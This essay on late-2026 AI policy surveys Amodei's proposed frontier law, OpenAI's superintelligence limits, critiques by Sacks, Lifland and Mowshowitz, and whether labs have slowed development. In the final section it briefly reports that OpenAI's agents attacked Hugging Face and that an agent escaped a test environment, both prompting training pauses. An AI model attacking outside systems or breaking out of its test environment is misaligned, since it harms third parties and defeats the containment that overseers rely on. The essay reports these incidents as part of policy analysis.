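The labs tried again on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, let the government block dangerous training or releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and he thinks people can build it safely.

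The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would loosen as safety methods improved. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Brockman, who signed it, had been one of the main donors to the campaign for lighter regulation.

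### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses adapting small models for their own use cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September he had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, saying that if they didn't, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture or playing election-season games.

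Amodei's outline is for frontier models, so a firm that adapts a small model to handle invoices would seem to fall outside it. Sacks's objection is stronger for a start-up that wants to reach the frontier, and it would also be stronger if the law were extended to smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and change. Amodei's proposal differs from what a monopolist would want in two other ways. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the new rules.

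Alexander had considered this kind of bargain in 2022, from the safety side. He thought that rules letting only three big companies research AGI, and making them do it slowly, would satisfy alignment researchers and delight the companies. As "a sort-of-libertarian", he disliked the idea, but he said he would go along with it if nothing else worked.

### Where the main division lies

By late 2026, researchers' views of AI's dangers were no longer a good guide to whether they worked on safety or capabilities. According to reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones.

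Tegmark's two camps fit events better, but he also thought that a preference for voluntary commitments over binding law identified the camp that would build. Amodei no longer has that preference. He wants Congress to give the government power to block his company's training runs, though he still rejects a halt to development.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He welcomes most of the proposals but argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would resume only if talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

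Much of this disagreement is about how quickly alignment research can succeed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", while Lifland thinks doing so will take many years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40% today. If research halves the risk every year, it falls to 10% after two years. If research cuts the remaining risk by only a tenth each year, it is still about 32% after two years and takes about thirteen years to reach 10%.

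Amodei says that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China, and that this lead is rarely longer than 6 to 12 months. An extra year or two would use up all of that lead and probably more, so his plan needs either an agreement with China or a longer lead, which he hopes export controls on chips will help to secure. Lifland complains that the November essay says little about international agreement.

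The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's basic strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, but he disputes that the net effect is bad. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz replies that the strategy makes rivals race to superintelligence as well as to better practices, which is a poor exchange if even the best practices are "woefully inadequate". His objection is the current form of the claim that safety and capabilities research reinforce each other.

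In Washington, the dispute is over whether to have binding rules. Amodei, Lifland and Mowshowitz want them, while Sacks and Leading the Future oppose them. Not all opponents deny that AI is dangerous. Sacks's main arguments concern China and start-ups, and a person could make both while thinking the risk quite high. For now, what becomes law depends on this dispute. If Congress passed something like Amodei's five principles, the disagreement over whether to slow down or stop would matter much more, because the government would then have the power to do either.

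### Has anyone actually slowed down?

Safety concerns have delayed capabilities work in a few documented cases. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, it again paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from another test environment. It says this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

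Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are seldom more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated what it does to the arrival of dangerous capabilities and got a median delay of two or three days, though they think their model makes it slightly too short. The figure is so low because Anthropic's researchers carry on improving their methods while the big training run waits. A wait before using new models for research affects the research itself, so it has more effect:

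| Rule, if companies keep to it while AI takes over AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

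None of these delays can easily be credited to the people who campaigned for them. OpenAI stopped because its own systems had misbehaved. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. He announced it less than three months after an engineer's public resignation and a summer of petitions, so pressure from his own staff may have played a part, but nobody has published evidence of how Anthropic made the decision. The 2023 letter got more than 30,000 signatures, but no frontier lab announced a pause in response. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.
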